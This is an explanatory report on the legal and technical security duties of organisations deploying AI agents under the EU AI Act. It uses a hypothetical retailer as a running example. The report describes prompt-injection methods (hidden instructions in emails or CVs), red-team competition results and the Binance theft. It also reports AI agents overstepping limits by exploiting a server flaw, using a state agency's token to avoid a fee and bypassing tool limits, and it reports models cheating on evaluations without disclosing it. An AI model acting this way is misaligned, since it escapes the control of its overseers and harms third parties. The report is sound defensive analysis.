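# Security and robustness obligations for deployers of general-purpose and agentic AI systems

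## Who counts as a deployer, and what do security, robustness and monitoring mean?

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system under its own authority, such as a bank that runs a chatbot on its website or a shop that lets software handle refunds. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which gives deployers different duties from the organisations that build and supply AI. A deployer often does not write the software, but it decides what data the software may access, what the software may do and who monitors it. Most of a deployer's legal duties apply to those decisions.

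Some of the duties come from statutes about AI, but many come from older laws on cybersecurity, data protection, consumer rights and particular industries, which apply to a computer system whether or not it contains AI. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), records their agreement that AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes.

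### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained part of an AI product that takes in text or other data and computes an output. The AI Act defines a model as "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different products. Someone has to connect a model to an interface, and usually to data, before a business's staff or customers can use it.

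The result is an AI system, which is what a deployer deploys. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI system is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. For example, one employee might use an office chatbot to draft letters while another uses it to summarise contracts.

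An AI agent is a system that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment services. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's guidance page for businesses, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission concludes that the existing rules for models and systems cover agents, but calls its thinking on them "only preliminary".

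*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, by five features: an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The DRCF points out that many assistants can search the web, whereas an agent uses what it finds to complete a task with several steps.

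### A retailer with two agents

A hypothetical retailer has a parent company in Chicago, a subsidiary in Dublin, customers in the United Kingdom and Singapore, and turnover of €4 billion a year. It uses a refund agent, which reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds, and a recruitment agent, which ranks job applicants.

Nannini and colleagues list customer service agents that process refunds and recruitment agents that rank candidates among the most common kinds of agent. They observe that the great majority of agents share a basic design, a language model that calls tools. On their account, which laws apply to an agent depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

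A company of this size is also fairly likely to use agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

French central bank figures suggest narrower use. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) draws on a survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April 2026, which excluded retail and wholesale trade. Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI. A quarter of those, or about 17% of all firms of that size, used tools in a category that combines AI agents with coding tools. In the UK, use was very low in spring 2025. *AI Adoption Research*, based on 3,500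 telephone interviews commissioned by the British science and technology department (DSIT), found that 16% of businesses used any AI and 7% of those used agents, or roughly one business in ninety.

Most official statistics still count AI as a whole, and on that measure growth has been fast:

- In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% in 2025, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from the federal statistical office.
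- In the UK, the share rose from 16% to 32% in a year, as Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported from the second round of the government survey.
- In the United States, 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

These figures are not directly comparable. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, notes that surveys of senior executives produce far higher rates of AI use (71% of UK firms in one case) than surveys of direct use by workers or in particular business functions. Its own figures for June 2026 show that 35% of firms with ten or more employees use AI, and only a tenth of those users describe their use as extensive.

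### How an agent works, and why its mistakes cost more

Suppose a customer emails the retailer that an €89 jacket arrived torn. The software around the model combines the retailer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's email into one text. From this text the model generates a plan, such as checking the order and then the returns policy. The model cannot open the order database itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the order number. The software runs the request and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and generates the next step. After a few rounds, it requests a payment of €89 to the customer, receives the confirmation, drafts a reply and stops.

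Each round builds on the one before, so an early error carries forward. If the first lookup returns another customer's order, the agent will check the wrong purchase against the policy and refund the wrong amount, though each later step may look sensible. The retailer's instructions and the customer's email also reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the retailer's instructions from those someone else has written into an email.

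A chatbot's output usually passes through a person before it has any effect. In DSIT's 2025 UK survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced. An agent carries out intermediate steps without that person's involvement. An employee can correct a chatbot's draft reply that offers €890 instead of €89 before it is sent, but if the refund agent makes the same mistake with a payment tool, the company pays out €890.

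An agent can leak data in the same way. If it can search every order and send email, it can email one customer's home address to another. The DRCF describes a similar case, in which an agent that manages an inbox inadvertently shares passwords or confidential messages. It also warns that people may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously. The recruitment agent moves no money, but a bad ranking can deny an applicant an interview before anyone at the retailer has opened the application.

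### Providers and deployers

Several companies are usually involved in an agent before it reaches a customer. For example, one firm trains a general-purpose model. A software company licenses the model, writes the instructions, connects the order and payment tools, and sells the result as a refund agent under its own brand. A retailer then buys the agent and uses it to handle real emails.

Under the AI Act, the first two firms are both providers. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The model maker is the provider of the model. The software company is the provider of the system, and the Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider". The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. The customer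 who wrote about the jacket is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

Information travels down the same chain. The provider of a system specifies its intended purpose and gives the deployer instructions that explain that purpose and how to use the system properly. Control is split among the companies. Only the model maker can retrain the model, and the software company decides which tools the agent can call. The retailer chooses which of its databases to connect, how much the agent may pay out unsupervised and which employees receive its alerts. A security failure can begin at any of these points, which is one reason disputes over responsibility are likely to be messy.

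One company can also be both provider and deployer. In the European Commission's text, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a retailer that builds its own refund agent on a licensed model and runs it under its own name holds both roles. This may become common. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Some of that software, though not all, will surely contain AI.

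Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a company must have over an outside contractor before it has "had a system developed" and so becomes a provider. It can also be unclear whether an employer is the deployer when staff use their own AI tools at work. The ONS found that 55% of British workers use AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that report using it. Employees with private chatbot accounts probably explain part of the gap. Their use at work is professional, so the exception for personal use does not apply, but whether it happens under the employer's authority may depend on what the employer knew and allowed.

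### Security, robustness and monitoring

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires some systems to be secure and robust, but its 68 definitions cover neither term. This report uses their usual meanings.

Security is the protection of a system, its data and its permissions against deliberate attack. Suppose a fraudster sends the refund agent an email with a hidden line, in white letters on a white background, telling it to send €500 to a certain account. This is prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The retailer can limit the damage by having its payment software refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card other than the one the customer paid with. This limit applies least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access and powers its task needs. It works even when the model follows the hidden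 instruction, because the payment software, not the model, enforces it.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when something goes wrong by accident. Suppose an agent checks whether a customer has already had a refund, but the order database is overloaded and returns an empty page. A fragile agent treats the empty page as proof that no refund has been paid and pays a second time, while a robust agent detects that the answer is missing, tries again and then hands the case to an employee. Robustness and security can overlap, since an attacker could have overloaded the database on purpose.

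Monitoring means watching and recording a system's behaviour in use to detect and correct failures. For example, the refund agent might pay out three times its normal total on a Monday, after the supplier changed the underlying model over the weekend. An automatic alert would reach a member of staff, who would pause the agent and read the log of its tool calls to find out which claims it had begun to accept. Monitoring matters more for agents than for most software because their behaviour can shift after launch, as they accumulate memory or as their supplier updates the model. Nannini and colleagues call this drift, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

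### Four kinds of rule

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone within its scope, and authorities or courts can enforce it. Some of its duties may start to apply later than the statute itself enters into force. The AI Act is in force, but its requirements for high-risk systems, which face its strictest rules because of how they are used, apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

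Regulators publish guidance to explain how they interpret a statute. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, notes that even the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not legally binding. Ignoring guidance is therefore not illegal in itself, but it is risky, because the regulator that wrote the guidance may later investigate the firm, and a court may treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Some official documents carry even less weight. The DRCF paper, for example, states that it is not a statement of regulatory policy.

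Technical standards are much more detailed. Experts agree on them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A harmonised standard is one that a European body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to it, a high-risk system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Much of the standards work for agents was still unfinished in early 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European draft on AI cybersecurity had not yet gone out for public comment at that time.

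A contract binds only the parties who sign it. The retailer's agreement with its software supplier might require the supplier to report a security breach within a day and give notice before changing the model, and might forbid the retailer from raising the agent's payment limit. Contracts often make a voluntary standard binding, but they cannot remove a duty that a statute places on the deployer. If the refund agent leaks customer data through the supplier's fault, the retailer may be able to recover its losses from the supplier, but it must still answer to the regulator for its own part in the leak.

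## How do deployed AI agents fail, and how well do safeguards work?

AI agents fail in three main ways. Outsiders can hijack them, they can make mistakes on their own, and they can exceed their instructions to finish a task. Any of these failures could lead the hypothetical retailer's agent to issue a wrong refund, but they require different safeguards. For example, a filter that catches hostile emails won't stop an agent from misreading order numbers.

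### Hijacking by an outsider

Much of the best evidence on prompt injection comes from public competitions, in which organisers invite people to attack AI agents, then count how many attacks succeed. Security specialists call such authorised attacks red teaming.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition to attack agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The 464 participants planted instructions in material that an agent would read, such as emails, documents and code, and tried to steer the agent without its user noticing. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. No model resisted every attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model matters a good deal.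 Newer models have since replaced both, and the organisers plan quarterly updates because such results date quickly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier, larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The average success rate was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they worked through third-party material that the agent read. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to an unauthorised refund, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A refund agent works mostly from text that strangers wrote, so the higher rate is probably more relevant.

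Some of the drop from 27.1% to single digits between 2025 and 2026 is probably progress, but the two competitions used different models and scenarios. The averages in the 2025 paper must also be based on a different count, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%.

Both competitions show that a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection, because an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack on the refund agent works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the fraudster has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the retailer switches to a model on which the attack works half as often, 0.5% of the time, that chance only falls to 63%. If it keeps the first model but limits the fraudster to ten attempts, the chance falls below 10%. Limiting messages per customer can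 therefore reduce the risk more than switching to a better model, although the fraudster can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

Real attack attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one email will probably stop a near copy of it, which helps the retailer, but a patient attacker learns from each failure. In the 2025 competition's data, the attack success rate rose towards 100% for most models within ten tries.

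Attacks also transfer from one model to another, but not reliably. The 2025 paper reports that its attacks worked on models outside the competition. By contrast, He and Zharmagambetov published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a family of Chinese models, but failed against every closed model they tried. Deployers cannot rely on other people's results, so they have to test their own agents with their own tools connected.

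Attackers can also reach an agent through channels other than email. An agent may call an outside service, such as a parcel tracker, and an attacker who controls that service controls part of what the agent reads. An agent with a memory may store a false note about a customer in March and act on it in June. Poisoned memory is harder to trace than a hostile email because the loss can come months after the cause.

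### The Binance theft

An attacker can also take over an employee's computer and use the company's AI tool from there. This happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's own account of the attack. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the laptop and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview with a coding assignment that installed malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, which they then used to compromise the computers of two wallet engineers. One of those computers held a token (a digital key) for deploying software.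 Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run a script, and five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

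Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames staff who let AI write their software, but its headline claims more than the facts support. The engineer in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. However, the tampered download was Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software, and Binance removed that infection months before the theft.

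Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the victim's AI tool the only new element of the hack. He says the poisoned software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and over-broad deployment permission were all familiar, and "none of it required a model".

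Segal's reading fits the timeline better, but the tool still mattered. Binance says the attackers used it to get from one engineer's laptop to two colleagues who worked on the wallets. An ordinary administration program with the same access might have served them equally well, which suggests that the tool's access mattered more than its intelligence. Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls afterwards. Since the attackers came in through an employee's computer, a model that reliably ignored instructions in strangers' emails might not have stopped them.

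### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can be unreliable even when nobody attacks it, and its average success rate tends to hide this. Suppose the refund agent completes a task correctly 95% of the time. If runs are independent, it will get eight in a row right only about 66% of the time (0.95^8). To do that 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.4% on each run.

The same multiplication applies within a task. If a refund takes five steps and the agent performs each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the refund correctly about 95% of the time. At 1,000 requests a day, about 50 refunds would go wrong each day, or about 18,000 a year.

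How the retailer can guard against errors depends on whether they are independent. If the agent always failed on the same 5% of cases, such as orders paid partly with a gift card, and never on the rest, it would get all eight identical runs right on 95% of cases, and the retailer could send gift-card orders to an employee. If the errors fall at random, the retailer can't identify the problem orders in advance and has to check results as they come in. A single pass through the test cases would give 95% in both situations. A deployer can tell them apart by running each case many times from the same starting point and counting how often every run is correct.

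An incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how such a mistake can reach the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a police tip form. The model submitted a message claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site described no suspect.

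Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". In Anthropic's view, the model appears to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, the model misjudged a case that its instructions didn't cover. The retailer would run the same risk if it gave its agent a list of forbidden actions and assumed that everything harmful was on it. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also blocks actions that nobody thought of.

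The false tip did little harm. Police said the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to an Associated Press report carried in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring was less effective than the spam filter. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

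### Going beyond instructions

In other cases from the same period, agents worked around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the incidents into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to bypass limits on a web tool. Some incidents involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

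Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In one case, a model could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Such a project is closer to ordinary office use than a security test is.

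Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. The pattern is still awkward for deployers, because persistence also makes an agent useful. For example, if a customer asks for a refund two days after the returns period has ended, an agent with permission to edit orders could change the delivery date and then issue the refund, and the payment software would process the claim as valid.

More serious cases come from cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and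 35%. The testers had set a hacking task, deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. A shop's refund agent works under none of these conditions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such an agent would misbehave.

After finding that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts (logs of what a model did in each run) for similar behaviour. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in all, and the wider search found no others as severe. Severe cases therefore seem rare, but most of the runs showed no sign of internet access and so offered little opportunity for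 them. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents, so a deployer that searches its logs once and finds nothing may still have missed something.

Milder forms of overstepping are common. AISI uses "cheating" to mean pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute had tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which combine overreach with deception. Such catalogues collect striking cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that the retailer should take its daily refund total from the payment system and not from the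 agent's summary.

### Defences inside the model

Developers can build some defences into the model and apply others to its inputs and outputs. In training, they reward the model for following its operator's instructions and ignoring any that appear in an email or on a web page. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

Both defences make bad outputs less likely. In the competition, some models resisted more than 99% of attempts, but none resisted them all. In October, after the incidents on real websites, Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

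A filter's test results depend heavily on who does the testing. A supplier can run its filter against a fixed collection of known attacks and report an excellent score, but real attackers see what fails and change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes tests of published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way, including a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences for prizes of up to $8,000. An attack counted only if the agent also completed its user's legitimate task, so an observer might have noticed nothing wrong. The adaptive attackers got past the defences. A retailer that hears of a filter with a 99% block rate should therefore ask whether the testers were allowed to adapt.

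### Defences around the model

System-level defences assume that the model will sometimes produce a bad request and limit what happens next. They take three main forms.

- **Limited permissions.** Besides the cap on refunds in the payment software, the retailer can let the agent read orders but not edit them. This would stop the agent that rewrites a delivery date, whether a fraudster prompted it or not.
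- **Separation of untrusted text.** One component reads the customer's email and passes on only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a reason chosen from a list. A second component, which can request payments, never sees the email. A fraudster can still give a false reason, but has no way to address the component that handles money.
- **Human approval.** The agent prepares a refund and an employee releases it.

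There are fewer measurements of these defences than of models. *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, a post by Dang on the blog of the company Cogent, describes an experiment in which researchers told five leading models to cheat, then applied one fixed policy whenever the agent called a tool. Successful cheats fell by roughly 79%. The experiment tested instructions to cheat rather than injections by an outsider, and one company's blog post is weak evidence for a general figure. It does show that a simple rule outside the model can prevent most failures, though not all.

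The benefit grows when a deployer combines defences. Suppose a rule at the tool call blocks 79% of the successes of the attack that works 1% of the time, regardless of how the attacker achieved them. The success rate per attempt falls to 0.21%, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 87% to about 34%. This is only an illustration, because the 79% comes from a different setting, but it shows why security specialists prefer several imperfect layers to one good one. A determined fraudster may still get through, which is the reason to cap the amount of each payment as well.

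Some defences fall between the two levels. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors test runs as they happen, using a model to sort actions into allowed and suspicious. If an agent tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like any model, the classifier can make mistakes, but an attacker now has to get past both it and the agent. Anthropic has also built tooling that blocked all the October incidents when the company tested them again. This was an easy test, since the company already knew what those incidents looked like.

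System-level defences can also fail because people set them up wrongly. In all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment, Anthropic and its partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. A deployer should therefore test the limits it sets by trying to exceed them, for example by ordering the refund agent to pay €5,000 in a test account and confirming that the payment software refuses.

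How well human approval works depends on what the employee sees and how much time they have. An employee who has to release 1,000 refunds a day will probably approve most of them without checking. If the agent pays small refunds on its own and asks for approval only above €200, the same employee might see 40 cases a day and check each one properly. The approval screen should show the order and payment records themselves, because an agent that has made a mistake will repeat it when describing the case.

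### What a deployer can control

Only the model maker can change how a model responds to hostile text or how readily it works around an obstacle. A deployer can choose a more resistant model and repeat its tests whenever the maker releases a new version. The deployer can usually add its own filter too, although the system's supplier may have to install it.

Deployers can implement most of the system-level defences themselves. The retailer controls the agent's data access, payment limits and alerts, and how many messages the agent accepts from one customer. It also controls the staff accounts and laptops through which someone could reach the agent, which were the weak point at Binance. Official lists of security controls include many of the same measures.

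The division is less clear when a company buys a finished product. The software may have no setting for a payment limit, or may let the agent edit orders because that was convenient for the supplier. A retailer that discovers this before signing can ask for a change or choose another product. After signing, it may still be able to set the limit in its own payment system.

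## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers?

A deployer can put most system-level defences in place itself, but the EU AI Act rarely requires it to. Its obligations depend mainly on whether the agent is high-risk. The retailer's recruitment agent is high-risk, so from December 2027 the retailer will in principle have to supervise it, monitor it and keep its logs. The Act has no provision on how the retailer should secure its refund agent, which is not classed as high-risk even though it reads strangers' emails and pays out money.

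### How an agent becomes high-risk

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed parts of the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the old and new wording together. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of product safety law or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses.

The product route covers AI that is either a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Software that only adds convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Few office agents will fall under this route.

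Annex III lists the sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent working in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a specific entry. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as the recruitment agent does. It also includes systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitor their performance.

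No entry resembles customer refunds. The outcome of the test does not depend on how much money an agent can move or how easily a stranger can hijack it.

New tasks can change the answer. If the refund agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would be evaluating their creditworthiness, which Annex III lists (with an exception for detecting financial fraud). If it took phone calls and inferred from customers' voices whether they were angry, it would be an emotion recognition system, which Annex III also lists. Inferring anger from the wording of an email probably would not count, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

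Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only an AI system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, and human involvement matters only when a provider claims an exemption. Angene (2026) concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that an employer's tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

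### The exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III but poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might work like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the vacancy they name.
- It improves the result of work a person has finished, such as the grammar of a letter a recruiter has written.
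- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and leaves any correction to a proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by finding the company's hiring rules for a recruiter.

None of these conditions helps if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An agent that ranks applicants by suitability for a job almost certainly does this. The Commission also states in the draft that assigning a score or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, so the recruitment agent would probably not qualify even without the profiling rule.

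*Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the exemptions offer employers limited relief. The firm expects purely logistical or informational functions to stay outside the high-risk rules if they do not shape outcomes. The retailer could therefore probably use an agent to book rooms and tell candidates their interview times without taking on high-risk duties.

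The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasons before selling the system or putting it into service, and register the system in an EU database. A valid exemption also frees the deployer from the high-risk duties, so the retailer depends on its supplier's judgement. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. A supplier that has registered a candidate-ranking tool as exempt should be ready to explain why the tool does not profile anyone.

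### Office chatbots and chains of agents

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. That purpose is easy to establish for a product sold as a recruitment agent, but harder for an office chatbot sold for almost any task.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. For example, a provider could not exclude hiring with a line in its terms of service if its examples promote that use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that it may set a high bar for providers.

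The Act firmly supports part of this approach, since its definition of intended purpose expressly refers to promotional materials. The Commission's treatment of a provider's silence is more open to challenge, because the definition refers to uses the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions recruitment has arguably not specified it.

If a manager at the retailer pastes 50 CVs into the office chatbot and asks for the best five, the retailer's duties depend on how the provider has described the chatbot. If the provider advertises it for every kind of office work, the chatbot is high-risk on the Commission's reading, and the retailer has to meet the duties of a high-risk deployer. If the provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold, but the retailer has given it a new purpose and may take on a provider's heavier duties under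 Article 25. A firm that has not prepared for either outcome should probably forbid staff to use general chatbots for hiring.

The draft's general principles also leave open whether a deployer's duties depend on what it uses a high-risk system for. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems whatever the task. Read literally, it could impose high-risk duties even on a firm that only uses a broadly marketed chatbot to draft letters. The legislators probably did not intend this.

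The Commission proposes to assess the connected components of an agentic system together. Suppose the retailer uses one agent to extract qualifications from CVs, another to compare them with the job description and a third to invite the ten closest matches to interview. Extracting qualifications alone may be a narrow procedural task, but the three agents together decide who gets an interview, so the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls this a helpful signal because it stops providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts.

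The draft is less clear about how far this principle extends. One paragraph applies it to agentic systems only when the linked parts jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph could mean that any component of an agentic system loses its exemption, and it refers back to a paragraph on an unrelated subject, apparently by mistake. The narrower reading makes more sense, because under the broader one an agent that books interview rooms could become high-risk just by exchanging messages with another agent.

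The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline of 2 February, and invited comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The final version will not be legally binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

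Guidance on deployers' duties is further behind. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 26. In a January news item, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), the Commission promised guidance on the high-risk requirements during the year. In the May draft, it still described guidelines on deployers' obligations as a future task, and none appear to have come out since. For now, deployers have to plan from the wording of Article 26.

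### The duties in Article 26

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 26* has twelve paragraphs. Ten would apply to a retailer's recruitment agent. The other two, on registration by public bodies and police use of biometric identification, do not concern a retailer.

The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions for use. For a retailer's AI recruitment agent, these instructions might specify the languages it can handle, the kinds of job it suits and the checks a recruiter should make. The retailer has to implement them through software settings, access rights and rules for staff.

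Deployers of high-risk AI systems have security obligations mainly through their duty to follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 15 requires the provider to build a system that is robust and resists attack, but Article 26, which covers deployers, never mentions cybersecurity. If the instructions require a retailer to give its agent read-only access to applicants' files, letting the agent edit them is a breach. If the instructions don't cover access, Article 26 sets no security standard for the retailer to follow instead. A buyer should therefore read the instructions before signing, and ask for specific security settings if they contain none.

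**Human oversight.** The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify qualifications or hours of training. The deployer may decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

The authority requirement matters as much as the training requirement. A recruiter who sees only the agent's top ten candidates, and cannot reinstate the eleventh, has little control. The retailer could show the recruiter a random sample of rejected applications each week and let them override any ranking.

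**Input data.** To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For example, if the retailer uses an agent to assess applicants for shop work, it should not give the agent comparison profiles drawn only from head office staff.

The Act defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly, so web pages an agent finds for itself also count. The retailer usually controls which sites the agent may visit, though not what their pages contain.

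This duty is poorly suited to prompt injection. A CV with a hidden instruction to rank the applicant first is still relevant to the agent's purpose, and removing it would not make the data more representative. Because the duty concerns data quality, a deployer that meets it may still have done nothing about hostile text.

**Monitoring.** The deployer must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider, which needs it to track how its product performs after sale. Article 26 sets no interval, but an agent whose behaviour can shift when its supplier updates the model needs more than a yearly review. If an agent rejects applicants every day, its deployer would struggle to defend taking as long to find a problem as Anthropic took to discover its model's false police tip.

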